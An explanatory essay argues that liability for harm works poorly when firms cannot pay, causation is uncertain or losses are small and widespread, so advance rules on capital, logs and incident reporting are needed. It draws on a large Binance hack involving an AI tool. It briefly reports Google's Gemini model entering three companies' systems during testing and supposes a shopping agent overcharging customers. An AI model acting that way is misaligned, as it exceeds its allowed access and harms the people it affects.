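If every company had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would have a reason to take any precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented. Regulators would not need to know which precautions those were. The argument assumes that the company can pay. Suppose that an exchange with $500 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of losing $6.3 billion of its customers' money:

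1% × $6.3 billion = $63 million in expected harm a year

1% × $500 million = $5 million in expected cost to the exchange

A $20 million precaution that removes the risk is well worth taking, but the exchange would save money by skipping it. Doubling the damages would not change that incentive, because the exchange would still have only $500 million to lose. Regulators can correct this before any theft by requiring the exchange to hold more capital or insurance, or by limiting the amount it keeps in wallets connected to the internet.

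Binance is large enough to be an exception. According to ABC News, it had reserves in the stolen currencies that could cover 90% of the missing assets. In *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, Roberts (2026) expected the company to withstand the loss. Customers of a smaller exchange might have received only a fraction of their money.

It is also hard to prove what caused a loss. Suppose that 50 of every 100 attacks on companies using a certain AI tool succeed, and that only 30 would succeed without a flaw in the tool. The flaw then causes 20 of the 50 thefts, but nobody can tell which ones. Each victim can show only a 40% chance that the flaw caused its loss. A court that requires more than 50% would reject all 50 claims, and the supplier would pay nothing. If the supplier instead had to pay 40% of every loss, it would pay the right total, but a court would need good data on how often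 attacks succeed.

The Binance case has the same problem. If the attackers could have reached the wallet engineers without the AI tool, its supplier can argue that the flaw made no difference. A duty to keep secure logs of what the tool did, imposed before any harm occurs, would help a court decide whether that is true. A duty to report incidents would help victims who do not know that they have a claim. The AI Governance Institute reports that Google did not voluntarily disclose that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during testing.

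Individual lawsuits also work poorly when many people each lose a little. If a shopping agent overcharges two million customers by $15 each, the total is $30 million, but hardly anyone will go to court over $15. If 1% of them ask for their money back, the provider repays $300,000 and keeps the rest. A collective lawsuit or an order from a regulator could recover the whole amount. Binance's customers may have had similar small losses while the exchange suspended deposits and withdrawals, for example if they could not sell before prices fell.

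Liability therefore cannot replace advance rules on capital, records and reporting, but it can cover dangers that no rule anticipates. Before the theft, a regulator writing security requirements might never have considered an internal AI tool as a route between engineers' laptops, but a company that expected to pay for the consequences had a reason to consider it.
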